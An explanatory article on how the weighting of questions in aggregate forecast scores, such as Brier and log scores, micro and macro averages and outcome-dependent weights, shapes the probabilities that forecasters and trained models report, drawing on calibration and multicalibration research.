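# How the Weighting of Questions in an Aggregate Score Shapes What a Forecaster Learns

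## What does an aggregate score add up?

An aggregate score combines a forecaster's scores on many questions into one number, usually by some kind of averaging. Weather services use aggregate scores to compare forecasting methods, forecasting websites use them to rank their members, and AI developers use them to compare and train language models. The questions usually differ in difficulty and in how long they take to resolve, and one kind may make up most of the set. Whoever builds the score chooses how much each kind counts, often without meaning to, and that choice can change how much a forecaster gains from sounding confident or from admitting ignorance.

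A forecaster states a probability p between 0 and 1 for some event, such as rain tomorrow, and later learns the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A language model that answers a factual question and adds "90% sure" has also made a forecast, with p = 0.9 for the event that its answer is right.

### Scoring one forecast

A scoring rule turns one forecast and one outcome into a number. Two rules dominate in practice. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, (p − y)², so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that, among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. A forecast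 of 80% scores as follows.

| Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| It does not happen | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

For comparison, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 or −0.69 whatever happens.

The log and Brier scores differ sharply in how they treat wrong forecasts near certainty. If a forecaster says 99% and is wrong, the log score is −4.6 and the Brier score is 0.980. If the forecaster says 99.9% and is wrong, the log score falls to −6.9, but the Brier score barely changes, to 0.998. Metaculus gives these log scores in its *Scores FAQ* to warn against careless extreme forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, treat the choice between the rules as a value judgement because anyone who picks the log score has decided that 0.01 and 0.001 are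 quite different probabilities.

Neither rule gives a forecaster a reason to lie, which was the original worry about scoring systems. The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that they tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how each possible forecast would score than to predict the weather. A rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

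The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, so the total is lowest exactly when p = q, and reporting a different probability raises it by the square of the difference. Someone who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 80%, 0.17 from reporting 90%, and 0.20 from reporting 100%. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest only at p = q.

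Propriety is easy to lose. The most natural-looking rule of all, under which a forecaster's score is simply the probability given to what happened, does not have it. The expected score is now

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p,

a straight line in p, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. So the best report is 100% whenever the event is likelier than not, and 0% whenever it is less likely. Metaculus illustrates the trouble with a fair die and the question of whether it will land on six. Under this linear rule the true answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average and a false 5% earns 0.80. Under the log score the order reverses, with −0.45 for the truth and −0.54 for the 5%. More outcomes do not help. In Neyman (2024), *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a weather forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain expects 0.54 from honesty and 0.70 from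 promising sun.

### Adding the scores up

With many questions, the usual aggregate is a weighted average:

A = Σ wᵢ s(pᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here s is the scoring rule, pᵢ and yᵢ are the forecast and outcome on question i, and the weight wᵢ is how much that question's score counts. A plain average sets every wᵢ to 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that finite sums of proper scores are proper. Multiplying a score by a positive constant also doesn't change which forecast is optimal. So if the weights are positive and fixed in advance, the truthful forecast is still optimal on every question, at least for a forecaster who can answer each one separately.

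Some organisers set the weights openly. Metaculus lists the weight of any tournament question whose weight is not 1, and typically changes the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others in the same tournament. It also averages scores over time within each question, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts one twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day.

More often the weights are implicit, and depend on how many questions of each kind there are, how the organiser averages them, or how large the errors on them tend to be. For example, a set might contain 90 easy and 10 hard questions, where "hard" means that a reference forecaster would be expected to score badly. Two invented forecasters have these mean Brier scores.

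| | Easy (90) | Hard (10) | Average over all 100 | Average by kind first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.066 | 0.17 |
| Forecaster B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.13 |
| Share of the weight | | | 90% easy, 10% hard | 50% easy, 50% hard |

A wins on the plain average, but B wins when the organiser averages each kind of question separately and then takes the mean of the two results. Neither calculation is neutral. Averaging by kind makes one hard question count nine times as much as one easy question, while under the plain average A wins despite a hard-question score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% every time.

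Builders of AI benchmarks face the same choice, between micro-averaging (over all tasks) and macro-averaging (within each category first, then across categories). *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genomic data, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, and two of those categories hold 52 of the tasks. Macro-averaging cuts their combined share of the weight from 52% to about 15%, yet the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.988 between the two orderings of 40 models. Weights affect a ranking only to the extent that the forecasters have different strengths, as A and B do. In *GENEB*, the models sensitive to the weighting were those working outside the domain they were built for. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which tests search systems, publishes both averages. Its leaderboard shows the micro average by default, while its paper relies mainly on the macro average.

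Implicit weight can also come from the size of the errors. In the table above, the hard questions make up a tenth of the set but contribute nearly half of A's total penalty. The effect is stronger for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or wind speed. Meteorologists often score these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to every possible threshold ("will it be above 10 degrees? above 11?") and adds up the results. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, took an equally weighted average of the CRPS over two quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Under the CRPS, the penalty for a small error of a given number of standard deviations grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so the more variable quantity counted about ten times as much. Under the log score, the two counted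 equally.

When a statistician tests a model of a weather station network by predicting each station from the others, the isolated stations are the hardest to predict, so they dominate the average CRPS even though most of the data lie elsewhere. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes the result as "an implicit ranking of the importance of the different locations". Such a ranking is sometimes reasonable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts by county, where large counties produce large errors and probably should count for more because more people live there.

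### Calibration, sharpness and honesty

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no question means how close they are to 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. They propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

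Calibration is easy to achieve without sharpness. Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts of rain, for occasions on which it rained three times. Anyone who had written 30% on all ten would have been perfectly calibrated but would have told the public nothing about when rain was more likely. Under the definition used here, the real forecasts score better, at 0.095 against 0.21 for the constant 30%. On Brier's original scale the figures are 0.19 and 0.42, twice as large because he counted the squared error for "rain" and for "no rain" separately.

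A standard decomposition, which Waghmare and Ziegel review, accounts for the gap:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it does not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and for the Brier score it equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The constant forecast has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so it scores exactly 0.21. The real forecasts did better because their discrimination exceeded their miscalibration by 0.115. Because the score includes uncertainty, a forecaster can get a better score just by facing more predictable events, which is why Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of questions.

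Checking calibration alone can miss all of this. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which one forecaster saw the current state of the atmosphere and another knew only the long-run climate. Both passed the usual calibration test.

Honesty differs from calibration. A report is honest if the stated probability, or the admission of not knowing, matches what the forecaster's own information supports. A forecaster who sees a storm front and privately puts rain at 80%, but writes 30% every day because that is the long-run frequency of rain, is calibrated but dishonest. Someone who sincerely gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time is honest but badly calibrated. Proper scoring rules discourage the dishonest report from the start, because the forecaster expects a worse score from writing 30% than from writing 80%. They can penalise the sincere forecaster only after the outcomes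 are known, and that forecaster improves only by learning from the penalty.

### What a score can change

A score can affect the number a forecaster reports, the general rule the forecaster learns, and the questions on which the forecaster spends effort. Weights affect each of these differently, so a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The proofs above are about which number a forecaster should report. The forecaster's beliefs are already formed, so the only decision is what to report, and under a proper scoring rule the best choice is to report what they believe.

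A forecaster who learns a rule applies it to every question instead of choosing each number separately. In the statistical version, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, a statistician picks the parameter values that give a model the best average score over past cases, then uses those values to forecast every new case. If some parameter values describe the world correctly, optimizing any strictly proper scoring rule will recover them given enough data. If none do, the model has to be wrong somewhere, and the average score determines where. Even with unlimited data, different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and question weights have a similar influence on a model that must use the same parameters for different kinds of questions.

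Language models are in this position too, particularly when developers train them by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program, a person or another model gives each attempt a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Learning takes effort, which Neyman models with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An expert must forecast tomorrow's flip and may flip the coin today as many times as they like, at a cost of c per flip. An expert who reports 50% without flipping is as honest as one who flips a thousand times and reports what the flips suggest, but the thousand flips produce a far better forecast. All proper scoring rules reward honesty here, but they differ in how many flips they make worthwhile.

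So do weights. Suppose the expert faces the Brier score and settles on n flips in advance. The expected squared gap between the report and the coin's true chance of heads is then 1/(6(n + 2)). If the question has weight w, the expert wants to minimise

w / (6(n + 2)) + cn,

and the best choice is n = √(w/6c) − 2. With c at 1/2400 of a point, a question of weight 1 justifies 18 flips and a question of weight 4 justifies 38. The expert reports honestly in both cases, but the expected squared gap is half as large on the heavier question.

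## When do the weights change the best forecast?

The expert with the coin flipped it more often when the question carried more weight, but reported honestly either way. The same holds for any forecaster and any set of weights under four conditions:

- The scoring rule is strictly proper.
- The organiser gives every question a positive weight and fixes it in advance, so that neither the report nor the outcome can change it.
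- The forecaster wants the best expected value of the weighted sum, and not, for example, the best chance of winning a prize.
- The forecaster can answer each question separately. It can tell the questions apart, and its answer to one does not constrain its answer to another.

The proof needs little beyond the algebra for a single forecast. Let qᵢ be the probability that the forecaster's information supports on question i, and pᵢ the probability it reports. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the outcomes are correlated, so under the Brier score the expected total penalty is

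Σ wᵢ [(pᵢ − qᵢ)² + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)].

Each report appears in only one term, so the forecaster can minimise the terms one at a time. Multiplying a term by a positive number does not move its minimum, which stays at pᵢ = qᵢ. For any other strictly proper rule, that rule's expected score replaces the bracket, and its optimum is also at qᵢ. An error on a question of weight 1 matters very little next to one on a question of weight 1,000, but reporting a probability other than qᵢ still does not improve the expected score.

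Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) cover the case of fitted models in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. The average loss over a population is the average of the expected loss on each kind of case. If the model's predictions can vary freely enough between kinds of case, minimising this average recovers the true probability for each kind.

A weight can depend on a question's topic, its horizon or anything else the forecaster can see without changing the best forecast. An organiser can even draw the weights by lottery after the forecasts are in, because a draw unrelated to the outcomes only replaces each weight by its average in the expected score. The best forecast can change if a weight gives information about the outcome that the forecaster didn't have, such as a weight that turns out larger if the event happens.

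### One confidence for every question

Now suppose that the forecaster cannot answer each question separately. Take a language model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 55% of the time, but attaches the same confidence c to every answer. If easy questions carry a share a of the weight, its expected Brier score is

a[(c − 0.95)² + 0.0475] + (1 − a)[(c − 0.55)² + 0.2475],

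which is lowest at c = 0.95a + 0.55(1 − a), the weighted share of correct answers. With 80% of the weight on easy questions the best confidence is 87%, and the model is 32 points overconfident on the hard ones. With 20% of the weight on easy questions the best confidence is 63%, and it is 32 points underconfident on the easy ones. Switching to the log score would not help. When there is only one number to choose, every strictly proper rule leads to the same weighted share.

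An ordinary calibration check can miss the problem completely. Suppose a set has 80 easy and 20 hard questions, and the weights simply reflect those numbers. The model assigns 87% confidence to every answer, and its expected number of correct answers is 76 on the easy questions plus 11 on the hard ones, or 87 in total. Its calibration error over the whole set is therefore zero, but the error is 8 points on the easy questions and 32 points on the hard ones. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a macro-average over six subject domains because pooling all the questions would let the easy domains hide poor calibration on the hard ones.

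If the organiser of the same 80/20 set makes each hard question count sixteen times as much as an easy one, the easy questions carry 20% of the weight and the hard ones 80%. The best single confidence falls to 63%, although the model is still right 87% of the time. If the model can't tell hard questions from easy ones, its honest confidence on each question is 87%, but it gets a better score by reporting 63%.

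This doesn't contradict the separation result. The organiser fixed the weights in advance, but the model could not see them, and answers with heavy weights were more likely to be wrong. The weight and the outcome were therefore correlated, given the information the model had.

### Weights as a prior over kinds of question

Most forecasters have some idea which questions are hard. Suppose the model has a cue that flags 80% of hard questions but also 20% of easy ones. It can now give one confidence for flagged questions and another for the rest, but the best values for both still depend on the weights.

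| | No cue | Looks hard | Looks easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the weight on easy questions | 87% | 75% | 93% |
| 20% of the weight on easy questions | 63% | 57% | 75% |

The middle column comes from Bayes' rule, with the weights as prior probabilities. When easy questions hold 80% of the weight, the odds are 4 to 1 that a unit of weight belongs to an easy question. Hard questions are four times as likely as easy ones to look hard, so for a question that looks hard, the odds become even and the best confidence is 75%, halfway between 95% and 55%. When easy questions hold 20% of the weight, the odds start at 1 to 4 and fall to 1 to 16, which gives a best confidence of 57%.

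A developer who puts 80% of the weight on hard questions gets a model that behaves as if 80% of questions were hard, even when its users mostly ask easy ones.

A more accurate cue weakens the effect. If the cue were right 99% of the time for both kinds of question, the best confidence on a question that looks hard would be 57% under one weighting and 55% under the other. With a perfect cue, the weights no longer change the best forecast, and the separation result applies again.

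### Models that cannot be right everywhere

A model with one confidence is an extreme case of what statisticians call a misspecified model, one for which no choice of parameters gives the right probability everywhere. In the notation of Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, θ is the parameter that all the forecasts share. With question weights and the Brier score, the θ that scores best on past cases satisfies

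Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · dpᵢ/dθ = 0.

An overestimate on one kind of question can balance an underestimate on another, so the equation can hold without requiring zero error on any particular kind. The weights determine how large an overestimate is needed to balance a given underestimate.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, use the example of fitting a straight line to points from a curve. The line can't fit every point, and heavier weights on some points pull it towards them. Byrd and Lipton credit Shimodaira (2000) with the classic argument for using weights this way under covariate shift. In covariate shift, the kinds of case a model meets in use differ in frequency from those in its training data, but the chance of each outcome, given the kind of case, stays the same. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each training case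 by the frequency of its kind in use divided by that kind's frequency in training. If a training set is 80% easy and real use will be 20% easy, each easy question gets a weight of 0.25 and each hard one a weight of 4.

These weights make the average score noisier even when they are right. If scores vary equally on easy and hard questions, a weighted average over 80 easy and 20 hard questions is about as noisy as a plain average over 31 questions, because the 20 hard questions carry most of the weight. A model that can represent the truth gains nothing from the weights, since it would have found the same answer without them.

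The scoring rule has weights of its own, which Buja and colleagues explain through decisions. For example, someone might carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold c, with a loss of c for carrying it on a dry day and 1 − c for getting wet. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of such losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1, and the rules differ only in how they spread the weight. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives threshold c a weight proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%. The log score therefore penalizes a small miss near 99% about 25 times as heavily as an equal miss near 50%.

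Buja and colleagues recommend matching the score to the thresholds that matter to the user. They expect this to help most with models likely to be substantially biased, such as linear ones. A flexible model has less to gain from it, for the same reason it has less to gain from question weights.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives an example in which choosing a scoring rule is equivalent to choosing how to weight the cases. The true relationship is Y = X² plus noise, where X is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, but the forecaster fits a straight line. Patton considers a family of loss functions that all reward an honest report of the mean, just as proper scoring rules reward honest reports of probabilities.

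| Loss function | Best straight line | Forecast at X = 0 (truth 0) | Forecast at X = 3 (truth 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on low forecasts | 0.75 + X | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Squared error | 2X | 0 | 6 |
| More weight on high forecasts | −3 + 4X | −3 | 9 |

A forecaster who had included X² in the model would have reached the same correct forecast under all three loss functions. The lines in the table are also the ones that would minimize squared error if the mean of X were 0.5, 1 or 2, so in this example changing the loss function has the same effect as changing the mix of cases.

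For related reasons, the ranking of two forecasters can depend on the scoring rule. Patton proves that all proper scoring rules give the same ranking if one forecaster knows everything the other knows, both use correct models, and neither has to estimate parameters from limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can change with the rule. For instance, one forecaster might see a signal that moves the target up or down by 1 with equal probability, while another sees only rare crises, which lower it by 5 and occur 5% of the time. Both use their information perfectly, but loss functions that stress low values favour the crisis forecaster, and those that stress high values favour the other.

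The same thing happens with real forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff beat a panel of professional forecasters, who beat a survey of consumers. The order changes under loss functions that penalize overprediction more heavily than underprediction, or the reverse. Patton advises telling forecasters exactly which loss function will be used to evaluate them. When models are imperfect, the same advice seems to apply to the question weights, because a forecaster who knows them can at least choose which questions to accept larger errors on.

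### Where effort goes

Forecasters who research their questions also have limited time, so even those who report honestly on every question have to decide which ones to research. The next hour is best used on the question where the weight multiplied by the expected improvement in score is largest.

Suppose an expert in Neyman's coin model has 36 flips to divide between two unfamiliar coins, and the Brier score on one coin counts nine times as much as on the other. After n flips of a coin, the expected squared gap between the expert's forecast and the coin's true probability of heads is 1/(6(n + 2)). If the coin has weight w, one more flip reduces the weighted squared gap by roughly w/(6(n + 2)²). The expert does best when this reduction is the same for both coins, which makes n + 2 proportional to the square root of the weight. The heavy coin therefore gets 28 flips and the light one 8. With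 only four flips, the expert gives all four to the heavy coin and reports an honest but uninformed 50% on the other.

Giving a question more weight attracts effort only if effort would improve the forecast. Suppose the expert has already watched one coin land 98 times, with 49 heads, and has never seen the other. The honest forecast is 50% for both, and both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, so by that measure they are equally difficult. One flip of the new coin lowers its expected penalty by about 0.028, while one more flip of the familiar coin lowers its penalty by about 0.000025. The familiar coin would therefore need over 1,100 times the weight of the new one before it was the better coin to flip. An organiser who gives extra weight to questions with poor average scores, hoping that people will work harder on them, could easily be adding weight to questions like the familiar coin,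 where more work barely improves the forecast.

### Do the weights matter in large neural networks?

A large neural network often has enough parameters to fit every example in its training data. It then doesn't have to trade off one example against another, and there is good evidence that weights lose much of their effect.

Byrd and Lipton trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had mostly gone. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image. Networks that had the same weights but started from different random parameters agreed 78% of the time, so the weights made no more difference than the random start.

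In a simple classifier, the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly like e^(−m), where m measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing m by ln 256, about 5.5. This shift is large while m is small, but it matters less as training keeps scaling up the parameters and m grows. Mathematicians have proved for some linear networks that, in the limit, the boundary depends only on where the examples lie and not on how much each one counts.

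Later work has mostly supported the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of it in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), they found that weights on common loss functions do not alter the final model but can speed up learning from imbalanced data. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found a strong early effect that faded.

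Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, looked at the early phase more closely. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, learning to tell rare classes apart takes longer than learning to tell common ones apart, by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance (here √10, or roughly 3.2). Suitable weights close that gap, but training eventually reaches the same solution with or without them.

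This is only limited reassurance for someone who wants good probabilities. Developers often stop training well before the effect has faded. They typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton found that the most extreme weights still had an effect until after more than 100. L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the weights' influence, because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Developers also sometimes retrain only a network's last layer, which may have too few parameters to fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* studies how to choose weights in that setting.

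When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the network's answers shifted towards the animal with more examples, and weighting the remaining examples to compensate did not shift them back. The implicit weights that come from the number of questions may therefore be harder to undo than weights in a formula, because removing a question also removes what the network could have learned from it.

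Most importantly, these experiments measure which answer a network picks and provide little information about how sure it is. A network that fits its training data perfectly escapes the trade-off in a way that is bad for forecasting, because its loss keeps falling as the probability it gives to each known outcome approaches 100%. If it trains on 100 hard questions and should expect to get 55 right, it memorises the 100 outcomes and never learns to be 55% confident. Byrd and Lipton mention that a network's log score on new data can start getting worse during this phase even while it picks more right answers.

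### Calibration within every group

The pooled forecaster's 87% is right on average but wrong for each kind of question. One response is to require calibration within each kind. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a collection, including groups that overlap. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives the example of a hospital's risk score. A score that is calibrated over all patients could still be too high for older patients and too low for patients of a particular clinic. Multicalibration rules out such errors for every group in the collection.

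Formally, let g(X) be 1 for cases in a group and 0 for the rest. A forecaster p has multicalibration error at most ε if, for every group g,

Σᵥ |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y)]| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the values v that the forecaster reports. In words, take the cases in the group that received forecast v, compare v with how often the event happened, multiply the gap by the share of all cases involved, and add up. With 80% easy questions, the forecaster who always says 87% has an error of 0 over the whole set, but 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 on the hard group and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 on the easy one.

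If a forecaster is exactly calibrated on both easy and hard questions, changing how much each kind counts cannot make it look overconfident or underconfident. Of the easy questions to which it gave a 70% chance, 70% came true. The same holds for the hard ones, so the combined rate is 70% whatever the weights.

The guarantee is weak for rare kinds of question because the error is weighted by the group's share of the set. Forecasts on a kind that makes up 1% of the set can be off by 32 percentage points and contribute an error of only 0.0032. Rare kinds therefore get little protection unless the organiser sets ε very low or measures calibration separately inside each group. The forecaster also has to be able to tell which group a question belongs to. With only the noisy cue from the earlier example, a model can be calibrated on questions that look hard, but no choice of confidence will calibrate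 it on both the truly hard and the truly easy questions.

The original method for achieving multicalibration starts from any forecaster and looks for a group and a forecast value where the average outcome differs from the forecast. It shifts those forecasts to correct the gap and repeats until it finds no gap larger than some tolerance γ. Each correction lowers the expected Brier score by more than γ², and the score cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop, after at most 100 corrections if γ = 0.1. Better calibration within groups therefore doesn't require a worse overall score, as long as the forecaster can become more complex.

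This suggests that a large enough model might become multicalibrated by minimising its ordinary loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this. If the best network of a given size were badly calibrated on some group that a small network can identify, then adding that small network to it would noticeably lower the loss. Since the total possible reduction in loss is limited, this can be true for only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the network with the lowest loss is multicalibrated for all such groups. The theorem assumes that training finds a network close to the best one, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee about the algorithms developers use. The result also fails for small families of models such as logistic regression, where the best model need not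 be calibrated even overall.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text. They scored each model by its calibration error on the worst of 10 to 20 groups. For simple neural networks on tabular data, ordinary training did as well as training followed by a multicalibration step. The extra step could help large image and language models and models that were initially poorly calibrated, but it was sensitive to its settings and worked best with plenty of data. Simpler methods that recalibrate all forecasts together sometimes did nearly as well.

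The results at Meta are more favourable. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) train small decision trees to correct a model's forecasts, with the forecast itself as an input, and stop as soon as the log loss on held-out data gets worse. Across more than 120 of the company's models, this improved the log loss for 88.7% and the expected calibration error for 86.0%. The two sets of results are compatible, because these are overall measures, while Hansen and colleagues looked at the worst group, and Meta has far more data than most of their experiments used. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference.

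Theory also suggests that the main difficulty is getting enough data. Ordinary calibration needs relatively few cases because a forecaster can always report the overall average, and estimating an average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ cases when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, and that no method can do better. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of cases needed from 100 to 10,000 for ordinary calibration, and from 1,000 to a million for multicalibration.

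With a short, fixed list of groups, the number of samples needed returns to the order of 1/ε², because a forecaster can report the average for each combination of group memberships. But the number of combinations can double with each new group, so ten overlapping groups can make up to 1,024.

Often there are too many groups to list, such as when they include every group that a small decision tree could pick out. Okoroafor shows that learning is still feasible, but that an algorithm that searches the groups efficiently can need more data than one that goes through them all. For some collections of groups, it is easier to train a multicalibrated forecaster than to check whether an existing one is multicalibrated. Even estimating the existing forecaster's multicalibration error is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method probably does not exist.

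## What if a question's weight depends on its outcome?

An organiser who cares most about disasters might give a question ten times as much weight if the disaster happens. This outcome-dependent weight makes a dishonest forecast optimal, even if the organiser announces the rule in advance and the forecaster can answer every question separately.

Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one it reports. The question has weight w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it does not. Under a scoring rule s, the expected weighted score is

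w₁q · s(p, 1) + w₀(1 − q) · s(p, 0).

Now define

r = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

Dividing the expected score by w₁q + w₀(1 − q), which does not depend on the report, leaves r · s(p, 1) + (1 − r) · s(p, 0). This is the unweighted expected score of a forecaster whose probability is r. The best report is therefore r under any strictly proper rule, including both the Brier score and the log score.

A forecaster minimizes the expected weighted Brier penalty by multiplying the honest odds by w₁/w₀, where w₁ is the question's weight if the event happens and w₀ is its weight if it doesn't. If an event has a 2% chance and the question counts ten times as much if it happens, the odds go from 2:98 to 20:98, and the best report is 17%. Reporting 17% instead of 2% lowers the expected weighted penalty from 0.192 to 0.166 but more than doubles the expected ordinary Brier penalty, from 0.020 to 0.042. With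 the same weights, the gap between the forecaster's belief and the best report is largest at a belief of 24%, for which the best report is 76%.

Anyone who knows the weights can undo the tilt with

q = w₀r / (w₀r + w₁(1 − r)),

which turns 17% back into 2%. This only works for forecasters who have fully adjusted to the weights. Applied to someone who honestly reported 2%, the correction gives 0.2%.

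If the weight also varies for other reasons, w₁ and w₀ are its averages for each outcome, given what the forecaster knows. This explains why the model that was right 87% of the time did best by reporting 63%. Hard questions counted sixteen times as much as easy ones, so its wrong answers had an average weight of 11.4 and its right answers 2.9. Putting these weights and the 87% into the formula gives 63%.

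### Questions that can close early

Suppose a question is due to stay open for 100 days, and the event can happen only on day 50, with probability 30%. The organiser averages each forecaster's daily scores over the days the question was open. If the event happens, the question closes at once, so the first 50 days make up the whole average. Otherwise, they make up half of it. For a forecast made in those first 50 days, w₁ is therefore 1 and w₀ is 1/2, and the best report is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%.

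Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the full scheduled period and giving every day after an early resolution a score of 0, which it calls score truncation. The first 50 days then make up half the average whatever the outcome, and the best report is again 30%. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Only a Yes can resolve it early, so without truncation a forecaster could start near 100% and lower the forecast later.

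Truncation has the odd side effect that the same forecast earns less when a question resolves Yes early. On the site's Baseline scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Someone who says 80% throughout gets +68 if the question resolves Yes on schedule, but only about +7 if it resolves Yes a tenth of the way through. Keeping the weights fixed requires this lower score.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that Good Judgment Open's scoring could reward a forecaster most for reporting 74% on an event with a 10% chance.

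Truncation fixes the average, but it can't stop forecasters from valuing early rewards more than late ones. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) points out that forecasters with this preference privately apply an outcome-dependent weight, even under a proper score. Suppose Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series of evenly matched games. She has a 50% chance of winning the series in the next game and a 25% chance of winning it in the last one, so 75% overall. If a forecaster values a reward after the next game 20% more than one after the last, the best report is 77%. If the question is whether Bob will win, the same forecaster should report 23%, because Bob could lose the series in the next game but can't win it until the last.

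Some forecasters do think this way. Sempere and Lawsen quote one who expected a lot of points if an antitrust question resolved Yes. A No would take years, and the forecaster said they probably "wouldn't care" by then.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in Metaculus questions, which they sorted by hand into 775 about events with a fixed date, such as elections, and 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on the others. The two groups differed greatly in topic and may have differed in who made the forecasts, but the pattern remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's forecasts across the two groups.

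The pattern is consistent with impatience but doesn't prove it. A Yes has to count about 1.6 times as much as a No for someone who believes 17.1% to report 25%. That is a steep discount, especially on a site where most forecasts earn only reputation. Forecasters who sincerely overestimate how quickly the world changes would produce much the same pattern, and balancing the topics would not necessarily remove it.

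Researchers can also create outcome-dependent weights by accident when they collect past forecasts. Suppose someone gathers every question that has resolved by today, including some with deadlines years away. A question with a distant deadline is in the data only if its event has already happened. Otherwise it is still open and has a weight of zero. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities. The forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed.

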